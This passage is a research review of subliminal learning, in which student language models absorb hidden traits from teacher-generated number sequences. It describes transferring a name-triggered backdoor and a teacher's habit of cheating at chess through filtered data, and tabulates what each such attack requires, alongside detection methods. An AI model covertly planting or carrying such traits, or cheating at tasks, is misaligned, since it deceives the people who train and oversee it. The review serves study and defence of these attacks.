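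Random noise also worked better than real digit images, and a constant image worked worst. Li and colleagues attribute this to K. Varied noise activates the hidden layer in many directions, so it is more likely to reach the ones that matter for digits.

Their guarantee holds only for the idealised single step. For longer training, they split the student's change into a part that always helps, a part due to drifting weights and a part due to other training examples. They assume that the last two average out to zero. The weak but persistent alignment that Kitkana and Arora measured is consistent with this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

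### How far this explains language models

In the usual language-model experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal and have it continue sequences of random numbers. They discard replies containing anything other than numbers, then fine-tune a student model on the rest without the instruction. When Li and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B, the student named the cat as its favourite animal in 91.1 per cent of answers, compared with 3.1 per cent before training and 2.9 per cent after training on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

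It matters here too that the student and teacher start from the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student built on the teacher's own model chose the cat 67.7 per cent of the time, up from 2.0 per cent. In students built on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and 0.7 percentage points.

The signal also seems to depend partly on accidental connections, as it does with randomly initialized auxiliary outputs. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added the same random noise to the weights of the teacher and the student, and the transfer of the preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. Noise should have weakened the transfer if the numbers carried the preference through meaningful associations, such as cats having nine lives.

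But the digit argument requires that training has changed the teacher's weights, whereas a teacher that only receives an instruction has the same weights as the student. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal state, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, almost no preference transferred. Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a layer's biases, so an instructed teacher resembles a copy of the student with slightly different weights, and the gradient argument applies approximately.

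Hadley and Gultepe disagree with Blank and colleagues about the vector. They found that students copied it from a teacher that had been steered directly, but not from one that had been given an instruction. The two teams defined the vector differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction changed the teacher's state, while Hadley and Gultepe used the model's response to requests for information about the animal. However, Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a working vector from the instructed teacher's data.

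Some apparent differences from the digit experiment depend on the training set-up. Blank and colleagues found that transfer in language models required both low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change to each weight matrix to a few directions, and an adaptive optimizer such as Adam. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) then obtained transfer from steered teachers with plain SGD, and also when they trained all the weights.

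*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the amount of data. With 25,800 number sequences, a student restricted to one direction per matrix named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for an unrestricted student. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student acquired a strong preference for cats. Training with plain SGD also passed on the preference when it used 100,000 different sequences, but not when it used 10,000 sequences repeated 30 times.

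Penalties on large weight changes also strengthened the transfer, even though weight decay can erode unused detail and so might have protected the student. Feng and colleagues suggest that such penalties favour simple solutions, and that a general shift towards cats is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising thousands of numbers. In the digit experiment, transfer peaked at an intermediate restriction of 8 to 64 directions, possibly because recognising digits is more complex than preferring an animal.

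### Skills, hidden triggers and images

A digit student trains on the teacher's exact auxiliary outputs, whereas a language-model student usually trains only on the tokens the teacher sampled. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that this difference can determine whether a new skill transfers. They trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary function that the student could not have already learned. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered ordinary instructions, and the researchers filtered out all digits and words related to the task.

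A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens explained 38 per cent of the variation in the function's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for the best linear formula. A student trained on the words the teacher chose explained none of the variation, although it learned to answer with four whole numbers.

Skills that a model already partly has are easier to pass on to it. A student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent after training on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, without access to the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. The student answered in French to 23.5 per cent of prompts containing a woman's name and to none containing a man's name. In a third experiment, a student trained on numbers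 generated by a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

Transferred traits can even affect how a model represents images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on number sequences using Qwen3-VL, a model that processes both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, representations of unrelated pictures moved towards the teacher's favourite animal, colour, pattern, style or object. For animals and colours, the average movement was about 5 per cent of the distance between pictures with and without the trait.

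The researchers then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. On one prompt for a favourite cute creature, a student that preferred cats raised the share of cat pictures by 8.9 percentage points. Students with a favourite colour or art style barely changed the pictures, although their representations had also shifted. The generator takes an object's colour mainly from the word for that object, so a small shift spread across the whole prompt has little effect on the picture, even though the colour can be decoded from the representation.

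Teachers instructed to hate cats also produced students that generated more cats, though the effect was smaller, so the students did not reliably learn the teacher's instructed attitude toward the topic.

### Detecting a transferred trait

Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait from the student's weights. They measured how strongly the weight changes pointed towards the representation of each of 12,688 English words. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them, including those with colour preferences that did not appear in pictures. The method requires the weights of both the student and the original model.

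Developers can also inspect the data before training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) shows that, under idealised sampling, no other instruction predicts the teacher's data as well as the one that produced them. Its method therefore searches for the instruction that makes the number sequences most probable. In 18 of 20 attempts, the recovered text named the right animal. The method sometimes worked even on data from which a student had learned no preference, so training data may still carry a hidden trait when the student seems unaffected.

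### What each attack requires

| Attack | Access needed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering an attribute | The representation of the victim's input | The ability to run the same encoder on labelled examples |
| Repurposing a classifier | The model's weights | A small labelled dataset for the new task |
| Reconstructing a prompt | Probabilities of D + 1 tokens at each step | The ability to run the model on many known prompts |
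| Passing on a trait | Influence over the student's training data | Usually the same base model for teacher and student, and for some skills the teacher's probabilities |

Developers can guard against most subliminal transfer by not training a model on text from another version of the same base model. This does not prevent a related attack called phantom transfer, in which a teacher model's filtered answers to ordinary instructions can pass a preference to a different base model. Feng and colleagues report that these answers still contain subtle traces of the preference, which people and language models can often find by reading the answers.
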